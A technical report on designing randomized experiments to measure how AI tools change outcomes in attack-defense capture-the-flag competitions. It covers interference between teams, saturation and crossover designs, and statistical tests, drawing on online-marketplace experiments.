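The example so far assumes that AI adds 3 flags to a team's captures whether or not its opponent also has AI. Suppose instead that a team's own AI raises its captures by 75 percent and its opponent's AI halves them. An unassisted team still captures 4 flags from an unassisted opponent and 2 from an assisted one, and an assisted team still captures 7 from an unassisted opponent. But when both teams have AI, each captures 4 × 1.75 × 0.5 = 3.5 flags instead of 5.

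| | If effects add | If effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has AI | 4 | 4 |
| Only the team has AI | 7 | 7 |
| Only the opponent has AI | 2 | 2 |
| Both have AI | 5 | 3.5 |
| Direct effect against an unassisted opponent | 3 | 3 |
| Direct effect against an assisted opponent | 3 | 1.5 |
| Effect of universal assistance | +1 | −0.5 |

The two columns have three of their four cells in common, and the same gap of 5 in mixed matches, but giving everyone AI increases captures in one column and reduces them in the other. A study with no matches in which both sides had AI could not distinguish the two columns, so any conclusion about whether AI for all favored attackers or defenders would be a guess.

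In the second column, τ and δ no longer have single values. An opponent's AI lowers an unassisted team's flag count by 2 and an assisted team's by 3.5. The correct calculation subtracts the opponent effect for a team that already has AI from the direct effect of 3, giving 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. Subtracting 2 instead gives +1, which has the wrong sign.

Karwa and Airoldi show that any outcome of this kind splits into a part that depends on the participant's own treatment, a part that depends on the others' treatment, and an interaction between them. With four cells the interaction is:

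Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

It is 5 − 7 − 2 + 4 = 0 when the effects add and 3.5 − 7 − 2 + 4 = −1.5 when they multiply.

There are good reasons to expect an interaction in hacking. If both teams use the same model, the defender's copy may find the same flaws as the attacker's, and AI-aided attacks would then lose most of their value against aided defenders. AI may instead add more against an assisted opponent than against an unassisted one, if only an assisted team can find a way past the patches that AI helped the opponent make. Limits on the outcome can also create an interaction, since a team that already captures nearly every flag has little to gain from AI. Scoring rules that multiply their components, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge, can create an interaction even when the tool's effects on attack and defense are separate.

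An interaction also makes the result depend on how many teams receive the tool. In the multiplying example, the direct effect, averaged over opponents, is about 2.6 flags if each opponent has AI with a probability of one quarter, and about 1.9 if the probability is three quarters. Two research groups could therefore run sound trials of the same tool and publish different direct effects because they gave it to different shares of teams.

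Definitions of the direct effect differ when teams affect one another's results. Bhadra and Schweinberger average it over the treatments other teams might receive, so it depends on the lottery that assigns treatment. Karwa and Airoldi argue that an estimand shouldn't depend on the experiment's design, and they define the direct effect as the effect when no other team is treated. Both definitions leave out the contrast between aided and unaided defenders, which is often the point of an attack-defense study. It is safest to report the average result, with its margin of error, for each of the four combinations of aided and unaided attackers and defenders, so that readers can calculate whichever effect they need. This is unnecessary if the study reports only average win rates, because the interaction between the two sides' assistance is then always zero.

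### Evidence from online markets

Companies that run online markets have been measuring interference for years. When they test a change on some sellers or advertisers, those participants may take customers from the rest, much as an assisted team takes flags from an unassisted one.

Blake and Coey (2014) analyzed the best-known case, an email marketing experiment at eBay, in *Why marketplace experimentation is harder than it seems*. Only one bidder can win an auction, so a customer who bids because of an email may beat one who didn't get the email. According to *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020), the simple comparison exaggerated the effect by about a factor of two. Blake and Coey found this by comparing auctions where most bidders had received the email with auctions where most had not, instead of comparing individual customers.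 Their correction may be incomplete, because a customer who loses one auction can bid in another. Later papers often repeat that such overstatement can reach 100 percent. That figure comes from this one experiment and Andrey Fradkin's simulations of search algorithms, which together are weak evidence for a general rule.

eBay's own engineers give an example in which two kinds of interference pull in opposite directions. In a test described by Wang, in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, some sellers get advice to avoid unrealistically high prices. If buyers move from the other sellers to the ones who lowered their prices, the treated sellers will sell more even though eBay as a whole sells nothing extra. But the other sellers may also watch their rivals and copy the new prices, which shrinks the measured difference. An unassisted team that copies an AI-written exploit shrinks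 the difference in the same way, so theft and copying could partly cancel out in a hacking trial. A modest gap wouldn't show that interference was weak.

The problem is clearest when the total can't grow, as with win rates, where one side can gain only what the other loses. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, imagine an advertiser who already spends its full $100 budget on ads that cost $20 each. The platform tests a better way of matching ads to users, applying it to only half of them. If four of the five ads now go to that half, the test shows $80 in revenue from it and $20 from the other half. Launching the improvement for everyone would still bring in $100.

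Liu and colleagues at LinkedIn built a design to remove this error. It splits users at random into two groups and divides every advertiser's budget between them, so that money can't flow from one group to the other. Everyone in one group gets the new feature, and no one in the other does. The difference between the two markets estimates the effect of launching the feature for everyone. Compared with this design, ordinary experiments typically showed "one to two times overestimation", which presumably means estimates two to three times the true size. The closest equivalent in hacking would be two separate competitions, one in which every team has AI and one in which none does.

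This works only if half a market behaves like the whole market. That is plausible with millions of users but much less plausible with 12 teams, because splitting them in half leaves six-team competitions with fewer targets and fewer exploits to copy.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller error in a large Airbnb experiment that tested higher fees for hosts. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. They assigned fees to individual listings in a random quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest, so that close competitors there mostly paid the same fee. The estimated loss from the higher fee was 0.345 bookings per listing with individual assignment and almost 20 percent smaller, about 0.28, with cluster assignment. Because guests can still switch between clusters,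 the true error is probably larger.

Liu and colleagues thought interference could be strong enough to reverse a conclusion, though they hadn't seen this happen. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) shows how it can. Suppose a company tests higher prices on some of its products, and customers switch to the cheaper ones. The products with higher prices earn less, so the company concludes that raising prices reduces profit. If it had raised every price, customers would have had no cheaper products to switch to, and profit might have risen. Using published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities, Johari and colleagues found that every market they examined was susceptible to this mistake. That result comes from a model, not from experiments that went wrong. The same reversal appears in the flag examples, where the gap was +5 in two cases in which giving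 everyone AI reduced the average.

The experiment closest to a four-cell hacking trial took place on JD.com, a Chinese shopping site. Lin, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Experimentation in a Competitive Advertising Marketplace*, ran tests for many advertisers at once over three days and analyzed 16 campaigns that reached about 22 million users. For each campaign separately, they randomly made 70 percent of users eligible to see the ads and 30 percent ineligible. For any advertiser and its closest rival, users therefore fell into four cells, depending on whether they could see both campaigns, only the advertiser's, only the rival's or neither. The outcome was visits to the advertiser's product pages, which correspond to flags in a hacking trial.

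In the six campaigns whose own ads had a statistically significant effect, the rival's ads changed that effect by 32 to 122 percent. This change is the interaction between the two advertisers' ads. The opponent effect would be the number of visits the rival took away. In seven of the 16 campaigns, the sign of the estimated effect depended on whether the rival was advertising. Some of those reversals may be noise, since most of the campaigns had no clear effect and the test for interactions across all 16 was borderline (p = 0.064). The evidence for interactions was much stronger in the six campaigns with clear effects (p < 0.01).

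Lin and colleagues then looked at one advertiser against all 15 of its competitors. One competitor's ads tended to make this advertiser's ads more effective, and another's made them less effective. Once more than one competitor was advertising, adding others hardly changed the typical effect. Which competitors were advertising therefore mattered more than how many, and an exposure mapping that only counts assisted opponents could miss this kind of difference.

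### How far the comparison with markets holds

Dividing the result of a hacking trial by eBay's factor of two would be a mistake. Companies usually want to know what happens if they launch a feature for everyone, so they measure overstatement against that effect. By that standard, the gap in the flag example is too large by a factor of five. Against the direct effect, which is more useful for many questions about misuse, it is too large by a factor of about 1.7. For win rates, the gap is always exactly twice the direct effect, but this follows from counting wins and is unrelated to eBay's result.

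The source of the interference differs as well. In a market, participants mostly compete for something limited, such as an advertiser's budget or a traveler's one booking. King-of-the-hill contests and rankings work like this, but flag captures generally don't. After Ash steals a flag from Cedar, Birch can steal the same flag and, under many rules, get full credit. Cedar captures fewer flags because its opponents patch well or keep its players busy, not because other teams have used up the supply. Total captures can therefore rise or fall a lot, and market data are little help in predicting which.

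Market participants also seem to pay less attention to one another than hacking teams do. Holtz and colleagues found that in a given month only 13.3 percent of Airbnb hosts searched for specific dates in their own area and 21.3 percent looked at a listing there. They concluded that the interference came mainly from guests comparing listings rather than from hosts reacting to rivals. Hacking teams read their opponents' traffic throughout the game and change their plans in response. An opponent effect measured in one competition may therefore depend on how quickly those teams reacted, and could change as players get used to facing AI.

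Finally, the two settings differ in scale. With 15 competitors who each either advertise or don't, the JD.com advertiser faced 32,768 possible combinations. Its data covered 361,672 users, or about 11 per combination, so Lin and colleagues had to borrow information across similar combinations to get any estimates. A hacking trial might have only 40 teams. Its designers can't estimate how each opponent's AI affects each team, so they have to use a few broad categories of exposure. Two-team matches reduce these to the four cells, and because each team has only one opponent, the designers don't have to treat different opponents' AI as interchangeable within a match.

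## What does randomizing teams within one shared competition achieve?

The basic trial, in which a random half of the teams get the AI tool, is the easiest to add to an existing contest because the game doesn't change. With 12 teams, as in the DEF CON 34 final, the gap between the two groups' average scores can come close to the direct effect of AI, but it can't show what would happen if every team had the tool.

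### Drawing lots among teams

The lottery has to assign whole teams, not individual players. If researchers gave the tool to three of Cedar's six players, they could not measure the other three separately, because a team has only one score. The other three would also benefit from the tool, because teammates share exploits and patches. Twelve teams of six players therefore provide 12 observations, not 72, and an analysis that treats each player as an observation will usually report too small a margin of error.

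With so few teams, luck can easily put most of the strong ones in one group. To reduce this risk, researchers can rank the teams on past results, pair first with second, third with fourth and so on, and toss a coin within each pair to decide which team gets the tool. In the invented example with teams A to D, where AI was worth exactly 10 points, the six possible draws gave differences from −40 to 60. Pairing A with B and C with D leaves only four draws, with differences of 20, 10, 10 and 0, which still average 10.

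Past results are an imperfect basis for pairing teams, since teams change players and a high place in 2026 may already reflect AI use. A short qualifying round without AI would be better, but the groups still won't match exactly. In SEARCH, a trial that randomized whole communities to study new HIV infections, researchers matched the communities first and still expected imbalance, according to *Two-Stage TMLE to reduce bias and improve efficiency in cluster randomized trials*.

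Organizers also have to keep the unassisted teams from using AI. This is very hard online, where a player can open a chatbot on a phone or run a downloaded model on a laptop. At an in-person event, organizers can supply the computers, block other AI services, tie each account on the AI tool to one team and log its use. They should also check that the tool keeps no memory across accounts, or one team's exploits might reach another through it.

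If two of the six unassisted teams secretly use AI, the gap shrinks by a third under the simple model in the next part. Researchers should still compare the groups as the lottery formed them, because moving the two cheating teams into the assisted group would again let teams choose their own treatment.

### What the gap estimates when everyone plays everyone

Suppose a team's outcome follows this rule:

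outcome = μ + τ × (own treatment) − δ × (share of opponents assisted)

Here μ is the average outcome when nobody has AI, and own treatment is 1 for an assisted team and 0 for an unassisted one. If m of the n teams have AI, an assisted team has m − 1 assisted opponents out of n − 1, because it can't be its own opponent. An unassisted team has m. The expected averages are:

assisted teams: μ + τ − δ(m − 1)/(n − 1)

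unassisted teams: μ − δm/(n − 1)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the expected gap:

gap = τ + δ/(n − 1)

The formula no longer contains m, the number of assisted teams. Karwa and Airoldi derive a more general formula for networks in which only some participants affect one another, and it reduces to this one when every team affects every other.

The flag example had μ = 4, τ = 3 and δ = 2. To compare fields of different sizes, let the outcome be the average number of flags a team captures per opponent.

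| | 2 teams, 1 assisted | 12 teams, 6 assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted opponents of an assisted team | 0 of 1 | 5 of 11 |
| Assisted opponents of an unassisted team | 1 of 1 | 6 of 11 |
| Average of assisted teams | 7 | 6.09 |
| Average of unassisted teams | 2 | 2.91 |
| Gap | 5 | 3.18 |

With 12 teams, the two groups face almost the same mix of opponents, so the gap between the groups overstates the direct effect by only an eleventh of the opponent effect.

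When scores always add up to zero, researchers can remove the remaining error by multiplying the gap by (n − 1)/n. Giving everyone AI can't change the average of such a score, so under this rule δ equals τ and the gap is τ × n/(n − 1). In the earlier table with the 2013 DEF CON score, AI raised Ash's score from 0 to 80 and lowered Birch's and Cedar's to −40 each, a gap of 120. With three teams, the direct effect is two thirds of the gap, or 80.

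Adding more teams doesn't help estimate τ − δ, the effect of giving every team AI. If τ is 3 and δ is 2, the gap between assisted and unassisted teams in a 12-team competition is 3.18 flags, and AI for everyone raises the average by 1 flag. If τ is 2.9 and δ is 3.1, the gap is again 3.18, but AI for everyone lowers the average by 0.2. The competition yields two averages, one for each group, but the rule has three unknowns. Every assisted team faces five assisted opponents and every unassisted team faces six, so the results can't show how a team's score changes when only its opponents' AI assistance changes.

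If the effects multiply, as in the earlier example, the gap also depends on how many teams have AI. Among 12 teams, the gap would be 3.18 flags with one assisted team, 2.5 with six and 1.82 with eleven. So a trial with six assisted teams gives little information about the advantage of being the only team with AI.

### When teams choose their targets

The formula assumes that a team's results depend equally on all its opponents, which may be false when teams choose whom to attack. Karwa and Airoldi's analysis doesn't cover this case because it takes the network of who affects whom as fixed before the experiment.

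Now let the outcome be flags captured per attack, and suppose that unassisted teams aim a share u of their attacks at assisted opponents, while assisted teams aim a share a at them. The gap becomes:

gap = τ + δ(u − a)

When everyone spreads attacks evenly among 12 teams, u is 6/11 and a is 5/11, which gives the earlier result. But if AI helps a team find weakly defended opponents, assisted teams may attack only unassisted ones. If the unassisted teams still spread their attacks evenly, the gap rises to 3 + 2 × 6/11 = 4.09. If they also attacked only assisted teams, perhaps because the rules reward stealing from the leaders, the gap would be 5, as in a two-team match. If each group attacked only teams in its own group, the gap would be 1. The same tool could produce a gap anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on whom the teams attack.

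Pairing can make this worse. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) points out that two members of a pair always get opposite treatments, so if one affects the other, an analyst can't separate the two influences in the data. Teams with similar past results may well be each other's main rivals. If every team aims half its attacks at its pair-mate and spreads the rest evenly, u − a is one half and the gap is 4 flags.

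Recording every attack lets researchers check whether the groups chose different targets. Adjusting the result for those choices is riskier, because AI may have influenced them. Having organizers run every exploit against every team is safer.

### Several competitions with different shares

To estimate δ, researchers need the number of opponents with AI to vary, which they can arrange with a two-stage design. They first divide the teams among several separate competitions and randomly choose what share of teams in each will get the tool. They then randomly choose which teams in each competition will get it.

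For example, 96 teams could play in eight competitions of 12. Three teams get AI in each of four randomly chosen competitions, and nine get it in each of the other four. With the flag example's additive effects, the expected averages are as follows (differences of 0.01 are due to rounding).

| | 3 of 12 assisted | 9 of 12 assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teams | 6.64 | 5.55 | −1.09 |
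| Unassisted teams | 3.45 | 2.36 | −1.09 |
| Gap | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0 |
| All teams | 4.25 | 4.75 | +0.50 |

Unassisted teams have six more assisted opponents out of 11 in the second column, which lowers their score by 1.09 flags. Having all 11 opponents assisted would therefore lower it by 1.09 × 11/6 = 2 flags, which is δ. Subtracting δ/11 from the gap gives τ = 3. The last row provides a check. Raising the assisted share by 50 percentage points raises the overall average by 0.5, so going from none to all would raise it by 1, which equals τ − δ.

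The design can also reveal an interaction, in which the gap between assisted and unassisted teams depends on how many teams are assisted. If the effects multiplied, the gap would be 2.91 flags in the competitions with three assisted teams and 2.09 in those with nine. A single competition would show only one of these gaps.

The calculation of τ − δ assumes that each additional assisted team has as much effect as the last. That may be wrong, because the first AI-written exploit that teams copy could change a game more than the next five. Researchers can measure τ − δ without this assumption by running some competitions with no assisted teams and others with 12, but they can't estimate τ from those competitions because none has both assisted and unassisted teams. To estimate both quantities, they also need competitions in which only some teams are assisted.

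For δ, the unit is now the competition, because all 12 teams in one competition share the same services, network faults and dominant opponent. If a very strong defender plays in a competition with nine assisted teams, the other 11 teams all capture less, which looks like an effect of their opponents' AI. The 96 teams therefore provide only eight observations for δ, four for each share. The direct effect is easier to estimate because each competition has both assisted and unassisted teams, so comparing them cancels out much of what is peculiar to that event. Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020), in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*, compare this structure to a split-plot experiment. For example, a farmer might water whole fields differently and plant several varieties in each field. Adding plots to each field helps the farmer compare varieties, but the number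 of fields limits what the farmer learns about watering.

The competitions must also be isolated from one another. They should use the same services, so that difficulty doesn't vary, and run at the same time, so that nobody can read another competition's write-ups first. Players who know each other can still exchange exploits between competitions. A team in a competition with three assisted teams might then receive exploits from a competition with nine, and the estimate of δ would be wrong.

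The idea comes from research on infectious disease. In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008), Hudgens and Halloran considered groups whose members can affect one another but not those in other groups. Bhadra and Schweinberger date serious study of interference to that paper and other early work.

Economists later used the term randomized saturation design, where saturation is the share of a group that gets the treatment. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, note that two familiar designs are special cases of it. One treats the same share of every group, like a set of ordinary 12-team trials, and the other treats each group entirely or not at all.

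Varying the share reduces the power to detect the average effect of treatment. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that this power falls as a design gets better at detecting effects on other people.

A French trial of help for young, educated job seekers is the closest parallel to a hacking contest, because the participants compete for the same jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomized the share of job seekers offered the program in each of 235 local labor markets to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. After eight months, unemployed people in the program were more likely than others to have found a stable job. But these gains didn't last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of people who weren't in the program. The net benefit was very small, so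 in this report's terms, τ was positive and τ − δ was close to zero. A trial in one city would have shown that participants did better than the rest, but not how much of their advantage came from displacing other job seekers.

Jiang and colleagues describe a similar trial of public health insurance in India, with 436 villages. Researchers offered enrollment to 90 percent of eligible households in 285 villages, 70 percent in 88 and 50 percent in 63. One aim was to learn whether wide coverage would crowd local hospitals and reduce the benefit to each insured household. No village had zero coverage, so estimating the effect of insuring everyone instead of no one would require extrapolation.

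These trials had hundreds of groups. Organizers of a hacking study would struggle to set up eight, because each group needs its own network, staff and teams. Even in vaccine research, two-stage trials are "rarely conducted or justified", according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*.

### Which tests remain valid?

One test works in a single competition however teams affect one another. It tests the claim that AI changes no team's result, whether or not that team uses it. If the claim is true, all 12 teams would have finished with the same scores under any other draw of the lottery.

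Researchers can therefore calculate what the gap would have been under every possible draw. There are 924 ways to choose six teams out of 12. For each draw, they label the six chosen teams "assisted", keep the scores the same and recompute the gap. The p-value is the fraction of draws that give a gap at least as large as the real one. If the real gap is larger than all the others, the one-sided p-value is 1/924, or about 0.001, which is the smallest possible. This is a re-randomization test, an idea that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

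The p-value calculation has to use the same random assignment procedure as the trial. With six pairs and a coin toss in each, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. Pairing can still make a real effect easier to detect, because it rules out assignments in which one group is much stronger. In the two-stage example, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight competitions get the higher share. With only four competitions, there would be six ways to choose two, and a test that compares competitions could never produce a p-value below 1/6.

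A low p-value shows that AI changed some teams' results, but not whether those were the assisted teams' own results or their opponents'. Suppose the tool only helps teams patch, so it reduces their opponents' captures (δ = 2) but doesn't change their own (τ = 0). Assisted teams still capture 2/11, or 0.18, more flags per opponent than unassisted teams, because each has one fewer assisted opponent. With enough data, the test would detect this gap even though no team captured more flags because it had the tool.

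The gap between assisted and unassisted teams can also be zero even when AI raises scores. Sävje and colleagues give an example in which every participant's outcome equals the number of people treated. In a hacking contest, this would happen if each assisted team found one exploit and all 12 teams immediately used it to gain a point. A team's own AI would add a point to its score, but with six assisted teams, every team would gain six points, and the gap would be zero whichever six were assigned AI. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that AI had no effect.

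Testing narrower claims requires more assumptions. Without interference, researchers could test whether AI adds exactly 3 flags by subtracting 3 from each assisted team's result and running the same procedure. Interference means they also have to specify how each team's result changes with its opponents' treatment. The additive rule lets them do this for any values of τ and δ, but the test can't distinguish τ = 3 and δ = 2 from τ = 2.9 and δ = 3.1, because both imply the same gap.

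Ordinary confidence intervals are less reliable because, as Sävje and colleagues show, the usual formulas generally leave out the extra uncertainty from interference. One team's assignment can shift many scores at once, so 12 results may contain less information than 12 independent results.

### How much can researchers learn without assumptions?

*Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (Basse and Airoldi, 2017) considers the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, which is τ − δ here. If researchers assume nothing about how participants affect one another, no method can estimate this difference without bias when the lottery never produces either of those assignments, and a six-six split never does. Without such assumptions, the average score with all 12 teams assisted is a separate unknown number, and no result from a mixed competition provides information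 about it.

If a separate coin toss decided whether each of the 12 teams got AI, only 2 of the 4,096 possible draws would give it to all of them or to none. There is an unbiased way to estimate the effect of AI from the scores alone under this design, but it is absurd. It multiplies the average score by 4,096 if every team is assisted, multiplies it by −4,096 if no team is, and reports zero after any mixed draw. In the flag example, it would report 20,480 in one draw, −16,384 in another and 0 in the other 4,094. The average over all possible draws is 1, the correct answer.

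More data wouldn't solve the problem. Basse and Airoldi prove that if outcomes lie between 0 and M, every method has a mean squared error of at least M²/8 for some pattern of outcomes, however many participants there are. On a scale from 0 to 100, that is a typical error of at least 35 points.

The proof of this worst-case result uses outcomes that stay the same under every mixed assignment and change only when every team or no team is treated. In a 12-team competition, it would be strange if assisting 11 teams had no effect and assisting the twelfth changed the results greatly. Researchers can rule out such cases with an assumption like the additive rule, but they should state the assumption.

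Sävje and colleagues reach a more optimistic result for a different quantity, the direct effect averaged over the treatments that the lottery might give everyone else. This effect is close to τ at the share assisted in the experiment. They show that if interference is limited, the simple comparison approaches this effect as the sample grows, even if researchers don't know who affects whom.

"Limited" here means that the average number of links per participant grows more slowly than the sample, if it grows at all. Two participants are linked if one affects the other or a third affects both. A single shared competition doesn't meet this condition, however many teams enter, because every team can affect every other. If Ash's AI-written exploit spreads to every other team, the coin toss that gave Ash AI assistance changes every score, and adding more teams doesn't average that out.

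However, the condition concerns only which teams affect one another, regardless of how strongly. Sävje and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison might still work if the effects became small enough. The additive rule assumes they do, since one opponent's AI lowers a team's result by only δ/(n − 1) in a competition of n teams. Trusting the gap from a large competition therefore means believing that no single team's assistance greatly changes every other team's result.

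Many separate competitions meet the condition, because a team can affect at most 11 others however many competitions there are. But the gap still depends on how researchers assign assistance. If they toss a separate coin for every team and pool all the results, assisted and unassisted teams face the same share of assisted opponents on average, and the gap approaches τ. If they assist exactly six teams per competition, each assisted team has one fewer assisted opponent than each unassisted team, and the gap stays too large by δ/11.

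## What does randomizing matches achieve?

In a shared competition, assisted and unassisted teams face almost the same mix of opponents, so researchers learn little about how much a team loses when its opponents gain AI. In two-team matches, they can measure this by holding a lottery before each match that gives the tool to neither team, one team or both. They then observe teams with and without AI against opponents with and without it.

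### Four kinds of match

Each match needs its own network, fresh copies of the services and no contact with other matches. Suppose researchers run 40 matches and randomly assign ten to each of the four conditions. Every match produces two results, one per team.

| Condition | Matches | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team has AI | 10 | 20 for Y(0,0) |
| Only the first team has AI | 10 | 10 for Y(1,0), 10 for Y(0,1) |
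| Only the second team has AI | 10 | 10 for Y(1,0), 10 for Y(0,1) |
| Both teams have AI | 10 | 20 for Y(1,1) |

Each combination gets 20 results, and researchers can calculate τ, δ and the interaction by subtracting averages, without assuming a rule for how the effects combine.

The 20 mixed matches alone would provide only Y(1,0) and Y(0,1). Their difference is τ + δ, which was 5 flags in the earlier example, and no analysis of mixed matches alone can separate τ from δ. Matches in which both teams or neither team has AI provide the missing quantity, τ − δ, which was 1. Half the sum of 5 and 1 is τ = 3, and half the difference is δ = 2. If the effects multiply, the same calculation for τ gives (5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25, the average of the direct effect against unassisted opponents (3) and against assisted ones (1.5). This average is sensible, but it doesn't show that the direct effect depends on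 whether the opponent has AI.

The mixed matches alternate which side gets AI because one side may have an advantage, such as a faster connection or a more careful operator. If the assisted team always played on that side, the advantage would look like an effect of AI.

Johari, Li and Liskovich (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, introduced a similar design for market experiments that randomizes both customers and listings. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) uses the simpler method of randomizing one side and examines which side to choose. In a one-sided hacking trial, a coin toss would decide whether the first team gets AI, and the second team would never get it. The first teams' results would show τ against unassisted opponents (7 − 4 = 3), and the second teams' results would show δ (4 − 2 = 2). This design needs only two kinds of match,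 but it can't measure what happens when both teams have AI.

Researchers have to randomize each match separately instead of randomizing once for the whole event. *Experimental Design for Matching* (Wang, 2026) studies how to compare two plans for pairing people, such as players in one-on-one games. The simplest design uses one coin toss to choose the plan for everybody. Its estimate is correct on average, but its error doesn't shrink as more people take part. The same would be true of a tournament in which one coin toss decided whether every team had AI or none did. Wang's estimator doubles the observed average and makes the result negative if the coin chose no AI. In the flag example, it would give either 10 or −8 when the true effect is 1, however many matches the teams played.

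### Teams that play both with and without AI

If each team plays several matches, it can have AI in some and not in others. The advantage of this crossover design is that each team serves as its own comparison. Suppose a strong team captures 8 flags without AI and 11 with it, and a weak team captures 2 without it and 5 with it. Comparing the strong team with AI to the weak team without it gives a difference of 9, and comparing the weak team with AI to the strong team without it gives −3. Comparing each team with itself gives 3 for both teams.

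Comparing each team's matches with and without AI cancels out stable skill differences between teams, but not differences between their opponents. If a team faces a good defender in its match with AI and a poor one in its match without AI, AI will look less useful than it is. Having the same two teams play each other under every condition would remove this problem, but they would learn a lot about each other from match to match.

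The main risk is carryover, in which an earlier match changes the result of a later one. A team may keep an exploit the AI wrote or remember a technique it learned from the tool. Its players may also improve with practice or get tired. Suppose a team normally captures 4 flags without AI and 7 with it. In the second match, every team captures 1 fewer flag because of tiredness, and a team that had AI only in the first match keeps half the benefit, or 1.5 flags.

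| Order | First match | Second match | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 7 | 4 + 1.5 − 1 = 4.5 | 2.5 |
| AI second | 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 2 |

The average difference is 2.25, although the true effect of AI is 3. The retained benefit causes this gap, because without it the two differences would be 4 and 2, which average 3. So giving half the teams AI first and half AI second removes the effect of tiredness or practice, provided that effect is the same for both groups, but it doesn't remove the effect of what teams keep from the tool.

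Using new services in every match makes old exploits useless, but players can still apply general knowledge from earlier matches, such as where to look for a certain type of flaw. Rest periods reduce tiredness but don't make people forget. Carryover between matches is mainly a problem with people, since AI agents can restart with no memory.

Carryover can also come from the opponent. A team that used AI yesterday may defend better today even without it, so its opponent is not really playing against an unassisted team.

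Online companies often use a version of the crossover called a switchback. Wang describes it as alternating the entire platform between the old and new versions, usually by the hour. An organizer could likewise switch AI on and off for all teams in a shared competition. But an exploit written during an hour with AI would keep stealing flags in the next hour without it, so the measured difference would probably be much too small.

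### A balanced schedule

New services also vary in difficulty. One solution is to run all four conditions at the same time on the same new service. The schedule below does this with eight teams, randomly split into four pairs. The entries show which team in a match has AI.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | Neither | Own team | Both | Opponent |
| Pair B | Own team | Opponent | Neither | Both |
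| Pair C | Opponent | Both | Own team | Neither |
| Pair D | Both | Neither | Opponent | Own team |

When the entry is "neither" or "both", the two teams in that pair play each other. Otherwise, each plays a team from another pair. In round 1, for example, the two teams in pair B have AI and play the two teams in pair C, which don't have it. With this schedule, a very hard service affects all four conditions equally, and every team plays once under each.

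Each condition also comes directly after each of the other three exactly once, so researchers can estimate how much one match affects the next, provided the effect lasts only one match. That assumption would fail if teams learned something lasting from the tool. Another weakness is that the teams in a pair meet twice, so they can use what they learned about each other the first time.

### Testing for carryover

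In the two-match example, researchers can test for carryover by adding up each team's flags across both matches. Teams that had AI first average 11.5 flags, and teams that had it second average 10. The difference of 1.5 is the benefit the first group kept in the second match. Without carryover, both groups would average 10.

This test compares different teams, so differences in skill don't cancel out. It can easily miss a carryover effect large enough to distort the result, so a high p-value is weak evidence that there is no carryover. It is safer to analyze only the first matches, when no team has used the tool before. They give 7 − 4 = 3, the correct answer, but with a larger margin of error. Researchers should decide before the trial which estimate they will rely on, or they may be tempted to choose the one they like.

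*Multiple Randomization Designs* (Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for buyers and sellers. Randomizing each interaction separately works well if the result depends only on whether that interaction is treated. If the result also depends on the share of the buyer's other interactions that are treated, the paper recommends varying that share so that the spillover can be measured. A hacking trial could give some teams AI in one match out of four and others in three out of four. If the second group does better in its unassisted matches, its players are probably still benefiting from the AI they used in other matches.

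If using AI teaches teams lessons they can't unlearn, a one-way switch may be better. In this approach, called a stepped wedge design, all teams start without AI, a lottery decides when each one gets it, and they keep it from then on. A team's unassisted matches therefore all come before its own use of AI. Researchers separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice by comparing teams that have switched with teams that haven't, in the same round. However, unassisted teams can still learn from assisted opponents, and by the last round there may be no unassisted teams left to compare.

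### Twenty-three matches between identical agents

*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports the 23 two-team Cyber Mayhem matches described earlier. Each team ran one attacking and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4, and the matches gave 46 team records. Twelve matches were draws, most commonly because neither team captured a flag or lost points for availability. Only 3 of the 11 wins came from captured flags, and availability decided most of the rest.

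The patching rate was 54.3 percent (25 of 46 records) and the break-in rate was 28.3 percent (13 of 46), with a reported p-value of 0.0193 for the difference. But every team had the same AI, so all 46 records belong to one cell, Y(1,1). The experiment compares two tasks done by assisted teams and can't show whether AI helps more with one than the other. Unassisted people might also patch more often than they break in, particularly under these rules, which gave each defender the administrator's password to its own machine and each attacker only a network address. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the results don't come from AI alone.

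The researchers didn't randomize or balance the order of agents or their settings. Team 2 won 9 of the 11 decided matches, although both teams had the same model and instructions. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6.5 percent of the time, so this one may be due to chance. A trial should still randomize sides, because if Team 2 had been the only assisted team, people would have attributed its 9 wins to AI.

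### Is it cautious to treat paired records as independent?

Balassone and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats all the records as independent. They acknowledge that the records come in pairs, since both teams play the same machine at the same time, but argue that ignoring this is conservative, meaning that it makes a significant result harder to get. Whether they are right depends on how the outcomes are related. If *a* is 1 when an attack succeeds and *p* is 1 when a patch does, the variance of the difference is:

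Var(a − p) = Var(a) + Var(p) − 2 Cov(a, p)

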